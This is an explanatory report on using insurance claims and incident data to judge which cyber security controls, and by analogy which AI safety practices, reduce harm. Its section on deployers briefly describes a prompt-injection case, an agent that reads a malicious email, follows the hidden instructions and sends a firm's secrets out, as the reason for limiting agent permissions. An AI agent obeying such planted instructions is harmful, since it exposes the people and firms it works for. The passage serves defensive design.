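# Using loss and incident data to judge which AI safety practices reduce harm

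## How insurers use losses to judge precautions

Insurers record whom they cover, what precautions those customers take and what losses follow. They use these records mainly to set prices, but they can also check whether customers with a given precaution, such as a sprinkler system, lose less than customers without one. In cybersecurity, insurers and brokers have used this comparison to rank security controls, which are measures that protect a firm's computers and data. Examples include tested backups and multi-factor authentication (a login that needs a second proof of identity besides the password). For firms that build or use artificial intelligence (AI), the equivalent precautions are safety practices, meaning anything a firm does to prevent or limit harm from an AI system, such as testing it before release or having a person approve its actions. There is little evidence about which of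 these practices prevent harm, and loss records are one possible source.

### What an insurer records

A firm that wants cyber insurance starts by filling in a questionnaire called a proposal form. Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms*, collected 24 of these forms from British and American insurers and brokers. The forms cover the firm's revenue, the kinds of sensitive data it holds and on how many people, past incidents (such as a network outage of more than 24 hours in the last five years), and outside suppliers such as website hosts and card processors. They also cover which security controls the firm has. Applicants report all this themselves, although insurers often follow up with an audit or an interview with senior technical staff.

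If the insurer accepts the firm, it starts keeping two more sets of records, which *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook on insurance pricing, describes as a policy database and a claims database. The policy database holds the dates of cover, the premium and the customer's characteristics. The claims database holds the date of each loss, the date the insurer heard of it, what the insurer has paid and what it still expects to pay. Both include the policy number, so the insurer can match every claim to the customer who made it. If it adds the answers from the proposal form, it can also check whether firms that reported a precaution went on to lose less. Romanosky (2022), a researcher at the RAND Corporation, proposed merging application and claims data in this way for cyber insurance, arguing that insurers did not know which controls reduce risk the most.

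To judge a precaution, an insurer needs to know when each firm adopted it. When a homeowner in the textbook changes the terms of a policy halfway through the year, the insurer splits the year into two six-month records, one on the old terms and one on the new. If a firm introduces multi-factor authentication in July, its year should be split the same way, but the insurer can only do this if it hears about the change. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (Nurse, Axon and colleagues, 2020), a study paid for by the insurer AXIS, reports on a focus group of 12 cyber-insurance professionals. The group said that insurers gather little or nothing between selling a policy and renewing it, and an underwriter added that some large clients' renewal forms cover only changes to the business and recent claims. After a claim, the insurer learns a great deal, including whether the firm was really doing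 what it had put on the form, but it has no such occasion to check firms that never claim.

Losses also take time to settle. Werner and Modlin describe a hypothetical claim for which the insurer first sets aside $18,000. When the insurer closes the claim, 17 months after the loss, it has paid $24,000 and recovered $1,000 by selling damaged property. Insurers learn of other losses late. The most recent year in any comparison therefore tends to look cheaper than it will turn out to be.

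### Frequency, severity and expected loss

Suppose a shop's chatbot promises a customer a refund that the shop does not offer. If the shop honours the promise and asks its insurer to cover the cost, it has made a claim, which is a policyholder's request that an insurer pay for a loss. Whether or not the shop makes a claim, the event is an incident, meaning one in which an AI or computer system contributed to harm. If an employee had caught the message before it went out, the event would have been a near miss, meaning one that could have caused harm but did not.

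A count of claims means little until one knows how much activity lay behind it. Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred. A cyber insurer can count it in policy-years, one policy-year being one firm with cover for one year. American workers' compensation insurers count payroll in hundreds of dollars, and for a driverless car or a chatbot the natural units would be miles or conversations. Frequency is the number of claims or incidents per unit of exposure. Severity is the average size of a loss when one occurs. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, the average amount an insurer should plan to pay out for each unit of exposure:

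expected loss = frequency × severity

*Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, gives an example from documents that insurers filed with American state regulators between 2007 and 2017. To price the computer attack cover in a policy for small businesses, one insurer assumed a frequency of 0.20 percent and a severity of $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. With a 35 percent loading for profit, the premium came to $153. Every customer paid the same, whatever its industry or security.

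To learn anything about a precaution, the insurer has to do the calculation separately for firms with it and firms without it. For example, a hypothetical insurer might spend one year covering 2,000 firms, half of which have the precaution.

| | With the precaution | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (policy-years) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims | 20 | 30 |
| Frequency | 2% | 3% |
| Severity | $150,000 | $200,000 |
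| Expected loss per firm | $3,000 | $6,000 |

The relative risk of a claim is the frequency with the precaution divided by the frequency without it. Here it is 2 percent divided by 3 percent, or 0.67, so the firms with the precaution made a third fewer claims for the same exposure. A figure below 1 means less harm with the precaution, and a figure of 1 means no difference.

Relative risk captures only the difference in how often the two groups in this table had claims. The first group's claims were also a quarter smaller, and the two gaps together (0.67 × 0.75) cut the expected loss in half. Some precautions would show up mainly in severity. A tested backup can make an attack much cheaper to recover from but does nothing to keep the attacker out, so an analyst who looked at frequency alone might conclude that backups were useless. However, a single large loss can distort severity. If just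 one of the 20 claims in the first group had cost $3 million more, the expected loss would have been $6,000 in both groups, with the relative risk still at 0.67. Actuaries guard against this by giving a small group's own record only partial weight, which they call its credibility.

The insurer has found an association but has not yet proven an effect. The precaution may have prevented ten claims. The difference may also be due to confounding, meaning that the firms that adopted the precaution were already better run, or held less data worth stealing, and would have claimed less anyway.

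Actuaries usually correct for this with a regression on several rating factors at once, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the frequency or severity when the others stay fixed. Werner and Modlin give the example of old cars, which look dangerous in a simple table partly because young drivers tend to drive them. A regression that includes both the car's age and the driver's age can separate their effects, but this works only for factors the insurer has recorded.

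Insurers also give premium discounts, called credits, for precautions. In the textbook's sample plan for workers' compensation, an underwriter (the person who decides whether to insure a firm and on what terms) may raise or lower the premium by up to 15 percent based on the quality of the firm's safety organisation, within an overall limit of 25 percent. The underwriter has some discretion over the figure, so a credit is poor evidence that a precaution works.

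The discounts that cyber insurers give for precautions may not be based on loss records. One Californian insurer in the filings that Romanosky and colleagues studied multiplied the premium by 0.80 to 0.90 for a firm that had a written security policy and reviewed it every year, and by 1.10 to 1.20 for a firm that did neither. At the extremes, the second firm would pay 50% more than the first. But some insurers told regulators that they had taken their rates from competitors or adapted them from other kinds of insurance.

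### From security controls to AI safety practices

Deployers and frontier developers take different precautions with AI. A deployer uses an AI system in its own products or operations. Examples include a bank with a customer-service chatbot and a law firm whose software summarises documents. A frontier developer builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, on which many deployers' systems run. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading examples. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it offers ChatGPT to the public.

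*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists what an insurer should ask a deployer of AI agents, systems that take instructions in ordinary language, make plans and act on them with little or no supervision. Trout and two co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a safety standard for such agents called AIUC-1, so they have a commercial interest in how insurers vet them. Most of the listed practices are concrete. A deployer can require a person to approve certain actions, and can log how often that person overrules the system. It can filter the system's inputs and outputs, and keep an earlier version ready to restore if a new one causes problems. It can also limit the agent's permissions. Under the "rule of two", an agent may do at most two of three risky things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data,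 and communicate with the outside world or make important changes inside the firm. An agent allowed to do all three could read a malicious email, follow the instructions hidden in it and send the firm's secrets to an outsider.

A frontier developer's precautions concern the model itself. Before release, the developer can test whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers, and train it to refuse such requests. The developer can also guard against theft of the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy. After release, it can watch for abuse and close the accounts responsible.

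Insurers have used losses to rank security controls, and losses might also be used to judge which of these practices work. This looks easier for deployers than for frontier developers. There are many deployers, and Trout and colleagues point out that two systems built on the same model can fail in very different ways depending on the safeguards around them. A comparison needs that kind of variation. There are few frontier developers, and a fault in one developer's model can affect all of its customers at once.

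Some writers want insurers to act before loss data shows which practices work. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that insurers should make full cover depend on practices such as adversarial testing, bias detection and incident planning, and should consider lower premiums for firms that do them well. It uses cyber insurance as its model and credits insurers' demands with improving protection across the industry, but it gives no loss figures for cyber or AI.

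Test results are much easier to get than loss data, and Trout and colleagues propose using them in place of claim frequencies until there are claims to count. The insurer, or a testing firm, would run the system on tasks like those it will face in use and count the failures. Such a test has the advantage of measuring the current version of the system to be insured, whereas a table of past losses averages over many systems, some of them already obsolete. But a test failure does not always lead to a loss. A chatbot that invents answers to 2 percent of test questions may cost its owner nothing if staff check every reply, and a great deal if it can issue refunds on its own. To estimate expected losses from a test score, the insurer needs to know from experience outside the test how often such failures cause losses and how large those losses are.

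Compliance with a standard leaves a similar gap, because a certificate may establish only that a practice exists. One specialist in Nurse and colleagues' focus group described how a firm can truthfully report a staff training programme while its staff fail more and more phishing tests. Standards also differ in what they ask firms to do. According to Trout and colleagues, AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards against hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and requires outside testing, while ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention hallucinations. The stricter standard may well prevent more harm, but finding out would mean comparing the losses of firms that hold each certificate.

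Trout and colleagues say that a credible standard "must actually reduce harm", and they offer electrical safety as a precedent. Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body that American insurers founded in 1894, introduced a standard in 1996 for a type of circuit breaker that detects dangerous arcing, and the national electrical code required the device from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell by about a quarter, from over 63,000 in 1996 to some 46,000 in 2019. The breakers may have caused much of that drop, but the totals include homes with and without them, and wiring and appliances also changed over those 23 years. A comparison of fire rates in similar homes with and without the breaker would be far better evidence.

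Nobody can yet draw up the equivalent table for AI agents from insurance claims. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on pricing insurance for agents, reports that systematic claim histories for them do not exist. It instead uses cyber claims to identify the components of a loss and engineers' reports on software failures to identify what goes wrong in operation. It uses the loss amounts in those records only to check that its assumed severities are plausible, and takes no claim frequencies from them.

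## What cyber insurance claims show about security controls

Insurance brokers are well placed to compare companies' security controls with their cyber losses. A broker arranges cover with many insurers, so it sees both the questionnaires its clients fill in and the claims they later make. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by the broking and consulting group Marsh McLennan, compared the two and ranked controls by how strongly they were associated with fewer incidents. The group sells insurance and advice on cyber risk, and it was building the results into its own model of cyber losses, so it had a commercial interest in showing that its data could identify the controls worth paying for.

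### Marsh McLennan's 2023 study

The group's broking arm, Marsh, had already listed 12 controls that insurers expected a firm to have before they would cover it. To test these controls, the analysts used clients' descriptions of their own security, taken from a questionnaire of several hundred questions, and American claims records from November 2020 to November 2021. They counted both claims that an insurer paid and notices of circumstances, in which a client warns its insurer of something that might lead to a claim. None of the notices in these records led to an insured loss. Over the year, 9.6 percent of firms had an event of either kind.

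The analysts reduced every answer to yes or no. Where a firm had to pick from a range, they set a cut-off, so that on one question about managing devices only the top band, 75 to 100 percent, counted as a yes. For each question they then compared the share of "no" firms that had an event with the share of "yes" firms that did, and called the ratio the signal strength:

signal strength = probability of an event without the control ÷ probability of an event with it

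Signal strength is the inverse of relative risk, so a higher figure is better. A value of 2 means that firms with the control had events half as often as firms without it.

| Control | Signal strength | Relative risk | Firms with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening (software that enforces secure settings) | 5.58 | 0.18 | 96% |
| Endpoint privilege management | 2.92 | 0.34 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 0.45 | 82% |
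| Security operations centre with automatic alerts | 2.19 | 0.46 | 88% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 0.46 | 24% |
| Phishing tests for staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 0.57 | 89% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 0.64 | 53% |

Hardening means replacing the weak default settings of servers, applications and network devices with secure ones. Endpoint privilege management restricts what staff can install or change on their computers. Patching means installing the software maker's fix for a known flaw.

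The two patching rows are hard to explain as simple cause and effect. Critical flaws are more dangerous, yet a seven-day target for patching them was associated with a smaller reduction than the same target for flaws one grade below. Firms that aim to fix even less urgent flaws quickly are probably careful about many other things, and the larger reduction may reflect that care. Firms were also asked only about their targets, which they don't always meet.

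Multi-factor authentication (MFA) did poorly. Its signal strength was 1.25 for firms that required it for remote logins, 0.85 for administrator accounts, and 0.84 for the most sensitive data and systems. A figure below 1 means that firms with the control had more events than firms without it. For administrator accounts they had about 18 percent more, although Marsh McLennan describes this as no discernible effect. Firms that reported requiring MFA for all three scored 1.44, and Marsh McLennan concluded that MFA works when a firm applies it broadly.

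That conclusion is less certain than it looks. The third question begins "In addition to the capabilities listed above", so a firm that answered yes to it should also have answered yes to the other two. If firms read it that way, the group with all three is the same group that scored 0.84 on the third question. It could score 1.44 only against a different comparison group, such as firms with no MFA at all, and that would mean firms with partial MFA had fewer events than firms with full MFA. More likely, many firms answered each question separately, or the differences between these groups are mostly noise.

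### The firms without hardening

Hardening has the most striking figure in the study and the smallest comparison group. Only 40 firms in every 1,000 lacked it. How many events stand behind the 5.58 depends on how common events were. If 2 percent of hardened firms had one, the ratio implies a rate of 11 percent among the other 40, which is four or five events, and a single event more or fewer would move the ratio by 1.25. The study's own overall rate of 9.6 percent gives it a firmer footing. Combined with the published ratios and adoption rates, that rate implies roughly these numbers for every 1,000 firms:

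| Control | Events among firms with it | Events among firms without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 78 of 960 | 18 of 40 |
| Endpoint privilege management | 15 of 350 | 81 of 650 |
| Patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 12 of 240 | 84 of 760 |

By this estimate, chance affects the hardening figure no more than the other two, which are based on 15 and 12 events among the firms that had the control. But Marsh McLennan does not say how many firms it studied. If it studied 250 rather than 5,000, the hardening comparison would again depend on four or five events, this time among ten firms. The report also omits the number of events and the number of firms behind each answer, and it gives no margin of error for any ratio.

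The bigger problem is that those 40 firms are unusual. About 45 percent of them would have had an event within the year, compared with 18.8 percent in education, the worst of the four industries in the report. A firm that answers no where 96 percent of firms answer yes may lack many other protections, or may have given the form to someone who did not know the answer. Because the analysts tested each control alone, the ratio for hardening also includes the effects of everything that tends to come with it. They warn readers not to multiply or add the ratios because the controls go together in practice.

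They also published only the ten questions with the highest ratios, plus the three on MFA. When some of the differences are due to chance, the controls at the top of a long list tend to be those whose ratios were raised by chance, so a repeat of the study would probably give them lower ratios.

### The 2025 follow-up

Marsh McLennan repeated the exercise, this time with questionnaires from thousands of organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). The effects it publicised were much smaller. Its press release, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), reports that firms that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13 percent less likely to have a material cyber event than firms that did not. Firms with phishing-resistant MFA were 9 percent less likely to have a breach than firms with weaker MFA. Each 25-percentage-point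 rise in the share of laptops and workstations running endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches a computer for signs of an attack, was associated with a further 10 percent drop in the likelihood of a breach.

Four such steps, which take a firm from no EDR to full coverage, would together cut the likelihood by about a third, giving a signal strength of 1.5. The nearest equivalent in 2023 scored 2.23. Part of the gap may come from a change in the questions, since the new figures for MFA and EDR compare better deployment with worse, while the old ones compared firms that had a control with firms that did not.

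The older comparison had become harder to make. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that EDR adoption rose from 82 to 91 percent between the two studies and that MFA adoption reached 90 to 100 percent. Marsh's explanation is that a control no longer sets a firm apart once everyone has it. That is true of a firm's standing with insurers, but a control does not become less effective because other firms adopt it. As adoption rises, fewer firms without the control remain for comparison, until every common control has the problem that hardening had in 2023. The same article reports that the share of firms with patching targets for critical flaws rose from 53 to 89 percent. The 53 percent were firms that aimed to patch within seven days, so if the new question accepts any target, the rise overstates the improvement.

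In 2023 the analysts left response planning, backups and supplier checks out of the study because they did not expect these controls to have much effect on how often events happen. Two years later, response planning ranked fifth on that measure, behind hardening, EDR, monitoring and staff training. *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk* (Musselwhite, 2025) reported it as fourth the day after the study's release. Rehearsing a response cannot itself keep an attacker out. Marsh suggests that planning leads firms to improve their other controls, which may well happen, but it is at least as likely that firms with the time and money to rehearse were already better protected.

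### What insurers report from their own claims

Insurers can make the same comparison among their own customers, and for some controls they don't need a questionnaire. They can scan the internet to see which customers, including those who never claim, have a remote login page that anyone can reach. Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) gives results from Coalition, an insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders that also sells security services. Firms with an exposed login page for a virtual private network (VPN), which staff use to connect to the firm's systems remotely, were three to four times as likely to have an incident as firms without one. Firms with exposed remote desktop software were three to eight times as likely to report a claim. Another insurer, At-Bay, had found that firms running their own VPNs were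 3.7 times as likely to make a ransomware claim, according to Dark Reading's *Cyber Insurance* (2024).

Two insurers with different customers found similar figures, which makes the figures somewhat more credible. However, firm size probably inflates both. Coalition (2026) reports that businesses with more than $100 million in revenue had five times the claims frequency of smaller ones, and a large firm has more systems to leave exposed. Unless an insurer compares firms of similar size, part of the ratio reflects size.

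At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 100,000 policy-years, but many of its figures describe only the firms that claimed. Of the ransomware attacks in 2025 whose starting point At-Bay could identify, 73 percent began with a VPN. This shows where attackers get in, but judging the risk of having a VPN also requires knowing how many unharmed customers had one. The same information is needed to judge endpoint detection and response (EDR) products. The criminal group Akira was behind more than 40 percent of At-Bay's ransomware claims that year, and 60 percent of its victims had leading EDR products. If 90 percent of all customers had such products, those customers would have had 0.17 times the risk of an Akira attack that customers without them had. If only 40 percent had them, they would have had 2.25 times the risk.

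At-Bay's main recommendation is managed detection and response, a service it sells in which specialists watch a firm's EDR alerts around the clock. It reports that every Akira victim that escaped encryption had this kind of monitoring, and that none of its own monitoring customers made an Akira claim in 2025. The first finding is hard to interpret because At-Bay doesn't say how many of the encrypted firms had such monitoring too. The second depends on how many monitoring customers At-Bay has, which it also doesn't say. Coalition's ransomware frequency in 2025 was 0.32 percent. If At-Bay's was similar and Akira caused 40 percent of it, the expected number of Akira claims in a year would be 0.6 for 500 customers and about six for 5,000, so having none would be unremarkable in the first case but impressive in the second. The service may well work, since two-thirds of Akira's attacks came at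 night or on weekends, when few firms have anyone watching.

The sources of loss also change faster than researchers can study them. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) covers customers with average revenue of about $2 billion. In the first half of 2024, incidents at suppliers accounted for 81.5 percent of its losses, and deception of staff for 17.7 percent. By the first half of 2026, the shares were 2.3 and 85.3 percent. A ranking of controls based on the earlier period would have favoured checks on suppliers, while one based on the later period would favour calling back to confirm payment requests. A few very large claims can cause such swings, which is one reason to judge controls that prevent incidents by the number of claims rather than the amount lost. Resilience, which sells a risk-management service with its policies, recorded no losses in early 2026 from attacks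 aimed at AI systems.

### Ranking the controls across 18 studies

No single insurer's figures settle much, so it helps to look for results that recur across studies. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from universities. Daniel Woods also works for Coalition, whose claims report is among the 18. To qualify, a study had to use data from real systems that real attackers could reach, test security controls or procedures, and measure an outcome that matters to the whole organisation. The last condition excluded, for example, studies of whether an antivirus program recognises a particular virus. The review also excluded studies from before 2017 because attackers' methods had changed so much since then.

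Woods and Seymour extracted 128 variables from these studies, each with a figure for its link to security outcomes. The figures were not comparable, because one study might give a ratio of claim rates, another the cost of a breach, and a third the number of infected machines. So they grouped similar variables and looked at how each group ranked within its own study, searching for controls that repeatedly came near the top.

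Reducing the attack surface, the number of places where an attacker could try to get in, came first. This group includes Marsh McLennan's hardening result and studies of open network ports and overly complex systems. Prompt patching came second. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, found that prompt patching was the most predictive of the technical variables it tested. Coalition found that customers with one unresolved critical flaw were 33 percent more likely to claim, and those using software no longer supported by its maker were 3.69 times as likely. Customers with monitoring and control of user privileges also made fewer claims, but the evidence for this is weaker. At-Bay's customers using Google's cloud email claimed at a rate of 0.07 percent, compared with 0.19 percent for those running Microsoft's email software on their own servers.

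The top two rankings, for attack surface and prompt patching, are less certain than the number of studies suggests. Marsh was a partner in three of the studies that support prompt patching, and these probably share many of the same insurance claims. The attack-surface group combines quite different measures, which partly reflect a firm's size. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse of its network, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 percent. A firm cannot reduce that part of its attack surface without shrinking its business. The number of studies also favours ports and patches over anything that happens inside the firm, because researchers have studied what they can see from outside.

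Most of the 18 studies compared firms with and without a control and did not try to isolate its effect. Woods and Seymour still found the direction of the results somewhat reassuring, because most of the evidence came from companies with products to sell, yet it favoured routine maintenance that a firm's own staff can do. They compared this to a healthcare industry whose research recommends fresh air and exercise. They found no support for requiring any particular product, and concluded that how well a firm runs a control seems to matter more than whether it has one.

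### Why MFA looks strong for accounts and weak for firms

Estimates in the review varied most for MFA. Meyer and colleagues (2023) found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99 percent for Microsoft business accounts. Doerfler and colleagues (2019) found that prompts on a user's own device stopped 94 percent of the attacks on Google accounts that began with phishing, and 76 percent of targeted attacks. Both companies were assessing their own products, and Woods and Seymour point out that a vendor is unlikely to publish a study in which its product fails. Even with generous allowance for that, these figures are far higher than the one in Marsh McLennan's data, where firms with all three kinds of MFA had only 31 percent fewer events.

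Woods and Seymour suggest that some of the benefit of MFA is lost when a whole organisation adopts it, because the rollout is patchy. Patchy rollout can explain the 31 percent drop in break-ins only if attackers look for the gaps. If they picked accounts at random, a firm that put MFA on 95 percent of its accounts and blocked 99 percent of break-ins on those would still see break-ins fall by 94 percent. For the drop to be only 31 percent, the firm would have to cover fewer than a third of its accounts. Many attackers do look for gaps, since one forgotten administrator account may be enough. Resilience quotes one of its security advisers as saying that few clients know what share of their privileged accounts are enrolled. Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk* summarises a podcast interview in which Woods made a similar point: some accounts cannot use MFA,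 and firms that say they require it often have exceptions.

More skilled attackers may also explain part of the gap. Marsh's clients include large companies, which may face criminals who can get around MFA, for example by taking over an employee's phone number. Google's lower figure for targeted attacks is consistent with this. But a control that stopped 76 percent of events would still have a signal strength above 4, so skilled attackers alone cannot explain much of the gap.

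A simpler explanation is that the two kinds of study count different things. Microsoft counted compromised accounts, which MFA directly protects, while Marsh counted cyber events of every kind, many of which involve no stolen password. Help Net Security reports that in Coalition's ransomware claims for 2025, attackers got in through software flaws in 38 percent of cases and through compromised credentials in 27 percent. If MFA had stopped 99 percent of the credential attacks and nothing else, ransomware claims would have fallen by about 27 percent, equivalent to a signal strength of 1.37, which is close to Marsh's 1.44. The match is partly luck, because many of Coalition's customers already had MFA, and stolen passwords would cause a larger share of attacks on firms without it. Woods put that share at 40 to 60 percent for attacks through VPNs, firewalls and similar devices, which would allow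 a signal strength of up to 2.5. Even so, a control can stop nearly all attacks of one kind and reduce a firm's total claims only modestly.

The figures below 1 still need explaining. Requiring MFA for administrators is very unlikely to cause break-ins, so something else must have raised the number of events among firms that required it. Single-variable tests like Marsh's cannot identify the cause. Large firms may have adopted MFA sooner and also been more attractive to attackers, or better at noticing and reporting incidents. Bias can also make MFA look more effective than it is. Woods and Seymour cite a study in which firms with MFA were less likely to pay a ransom, though MFA does nothing to restore encrypted files.

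### Backups and the cost of an attack

Backups mainly limit severity, so Marsh McLennan left them out of its 2023 study. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a firm's files and demand payment for the key, but a firm with a usable backup doesn't need the key. Aon, another large broker, found the expected pattern in its own data. Its *Tackling Ransomware* (2025) reports that MFA and phishing education affected the frequency of incidents, while backups were more likely to affect their severity. However, Aon compared trends across whole portfolios, and it acknowledges that matching each firm's losses with its own controls would be better. Among firms with more than $1 billion in revenue, ransomware claims became more frequent between 2021 and 2024 even as the firms' controls improved, which, taken at face value, would make the controls look harmful.

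Corvus Insurance's *Q2 2024 Cyber Threat Report* (2024) provides the most direct evidence from claims. Firms without robust backups were 2.38 times as likely to pay a ransom. Among policyholders that reported a ransomware incident, the median claim was 72 percent lower for those with a backup strategy, which Corvus attributes mainly to avoiding the cost of decryption. The average saving could be much smaller or larger, because the median barely reflects the few enormous claims that drive an insurer's costs. Firms with good backups may also have spotted the attack sooner, which could account for some of the difference. But some of them may have restored their files and never claimed, in which case the comparison includes only their worse incidents and understates the benefit of backups.

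Other evidence on ransom payments conflicts with this. The response firm Arete and the research company Cyentia found in 2022 that victims with backups were no less likely to pay than victims without them, according to Woods and Seymour. Of the victims that were able to recover, 65 percent paid, compared with 84 percent of those that were not. Both findings can be true if many firms had backups that failed or that the attackers had already compromised. A 2024 survey for *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes*, published by Sophos, which sells protection against such attacks, found that recovery costs were eight times higher where attackers had compromised the backups. Intruders who reach the backups have usually reached many other systems too, so the backups alone cannot explain the eightfold difference. Overall, the evidence supports tested, isolated backups much more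 than backups that a firm has only reported on a form.

Criminals have also adapted by stealing data and threatening to publish it. In 2025 Coalition's average loss was $138,000 when attackers only encrypted files, $205,000 when they only stole data and $299,000 when they did both. Attacks without theft made up 15 percent of its ransomware claims. Among Resilience's larger customers the share was 13 percent in 2025 and 7 percent in the first half of 2026. Backups can still limit the cost of an attack that combines encryption and theft, but they cannot get stolen data back. Coalition suggests that working backups helped a record 86 percent of victims refuse to pay in 2025. Resilience thinks extortion claims are rare partly because more clients use tamper-proof backups, with the share of clients reporting them up from 79.9 to 85.2 percent. Neither insurer supports its view by comparing clients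 with and without backups.

### How far the cyber record goes

The best-supported finding is that firms with exposed remote-access systems and unpatched software have more claims. Several insurers and researchers have found this, often using scans rather than firms' own reports, and investigations of individual attacks support it. Woods told Team Cymru that attackers exploited VPNs or firewalls in about half of the incidents in the forensic reports he had read. Insurers have good reason to warn firms with these weaknesses and charge them more. The evidence that tested backups reduce the cost of ransomware attacks is weaker but still persuasive, mostly because it is clear how backups would do this.

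Nobody knows how much any of these controls reduces harm. The published ratios for exposed remote access range from three to eight, and nobody has shown how much they would shrink if the firms compared were otherwise similar. The evidence also doesn't establish which controls work best. Hardening ranks first because of a question that nearly every firm answered the same way, and MFA's low rank depends heavily on what the analysts counted. A randomised trial would help, but Woods said in the interview that "No one wants to be in the control group". Insurers have not solved the problem privately either. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for the insurers' research body the Geneva Association, finds that insurers still struggle to distinguish their customers by level of risk.

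Coalition and At-Bay were both less than eight years old when they published the findings that Woods and Seymour used, so the record did not take long to build. The reviewers think older insurers may have had enough claims all along but lacked the expertise to collect good data on their customers' controls.

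## Deciding what to count: harm, exposure and practices in place

Anyone comparing AI safety practices has to define harm, exposure and what counts as having a practice in place before collecting data, because a different definition can reverse the result. Cyber insurers already had such definitions. A claim was the harm, a year of cover was the exposure, and a "yes" on a proposal form was the evidence that a firm had a control. These definitions suit AI less well because much of the harm never reaches an insurer, one chatbot may handle a thousand times as many conversations as another, and a practice such as human approval may cover only some of a system's actions.

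### Which harms to count

An analyst should count every claim that customers make, including those the insurer rejects. Insurers have examined and valued the claims they pay, but they sometimes refuse to pay because a precaution was missing, which makes paid claims a misleading test of that precaution. Ransomware hit the Canadian city of Hamilton in February 2024. CP24's *Hamilton taxpayers on the hook for full $18.3M cyberattack repair bill* (2025) reports that the insurer denied the city's claim because it had not fully implemented multi-factor authentication (MFA). The policy excluded any loss whose root cause was the absence of MFA, according to Global News (2025). In a table of paid claims, Hamilton would appear as a customer without full MFA and without a loss. Enough refusals like this would make MFA look useless however well it worked.

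Claims also leave out losses too small to be worth claiming and losses at uninsured firms. In addition, most policies that might pay for an AI failure were written for other risks. Trout and colleagues point out that AI losses fall under cyber, professional liability and general liability policies, and that an insurer often can't tell which of its claims involved AI.

Lawsuits are public and dated, and they name a defendant, but a lawsuit is only an allegation. The number of filings depends on what lawyers think they can win as well as on how much harm occurs. Trout and colleagues counted 173 suits over generative AI filed from 2023 to 2025. Their source includes copyright disputes between newspapers and model developers, which don't help judge whether a deployer's safeguards work.

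Incident reports also include harm that nobody insured against or sued over, but only if somebody noticed it and thought it worth reporting. A single report may describe one injury or a hundred thousand.

Near misses are the most plentiful of the four and the easiest to misread, because safety practices create them. If a firm has staff approve an AI agent's payments and they stop 50 wrong ones in a month, the firm records 50 near misses. An otherwise identical firm without the approval step would record no near misses but make 50 wrong payments. Near misses are useful for learning how a system fails, but a study should judge a practice by the harm that occurs despite it, and should look for that harm in the same way whether or not the practice was in place.

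Frequency and severity need separate tests because a practice can improve one while appearing to worsen the other. Suppose that 1,000 deployments have 30 incidents in a year, 20 costing $10,000 each and 10 costing $100,000 each, for an average loss of $40,000. Another 1,000 deployments have a filter that stops all of the small incidents and none of the large ones. Their frequency is two-thirds lower, but their average loss rises to $100,000 because only the large incidents are left. The total loss falls by a sixth, from $1.2 million to $1 million, so frequency alone would overstate the filter's benefit and average loss alone would make it look harmful. Other practices, such as backups and spending limits on agents, would mainly reduce severity.

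### Why a raw count misleads

If reports of chatbot harm double in a year, chatbots may have become more dangerous, people may have used them twice as much, or journalists may have taken more interest. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to separate danger from use that starts with a question in a fixed form: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the harmful event and T the period. For a shop whose AI agent handles refunds, the question might be "Among refund requests that the agent handles, how many end in a wrongful refund per quarter?"

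The analyst then estimates the total harm and the exposure in two successive periods. Confidence in each estimate depends on its source. In the top tier, the analyst takes the number directly from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings. In the second, the analyst builds it from several partial sources, and in the third, experts suggest a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst gives no estimate. The analyst rates confidence in the whole answer by the weaker of the two estimates.

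Comparing the two periods puts the question into one of four categories:

| Category | Harm per unit of exposure | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat |

A question is unclassifiable when the evidence can't establish one of the trends. This happened with two of the framework's other test cases, cyberattacks and deepfake scams, where the exposure is the number of attempts and attackers do not report the ones that fail.

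### The self-harm case

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025.

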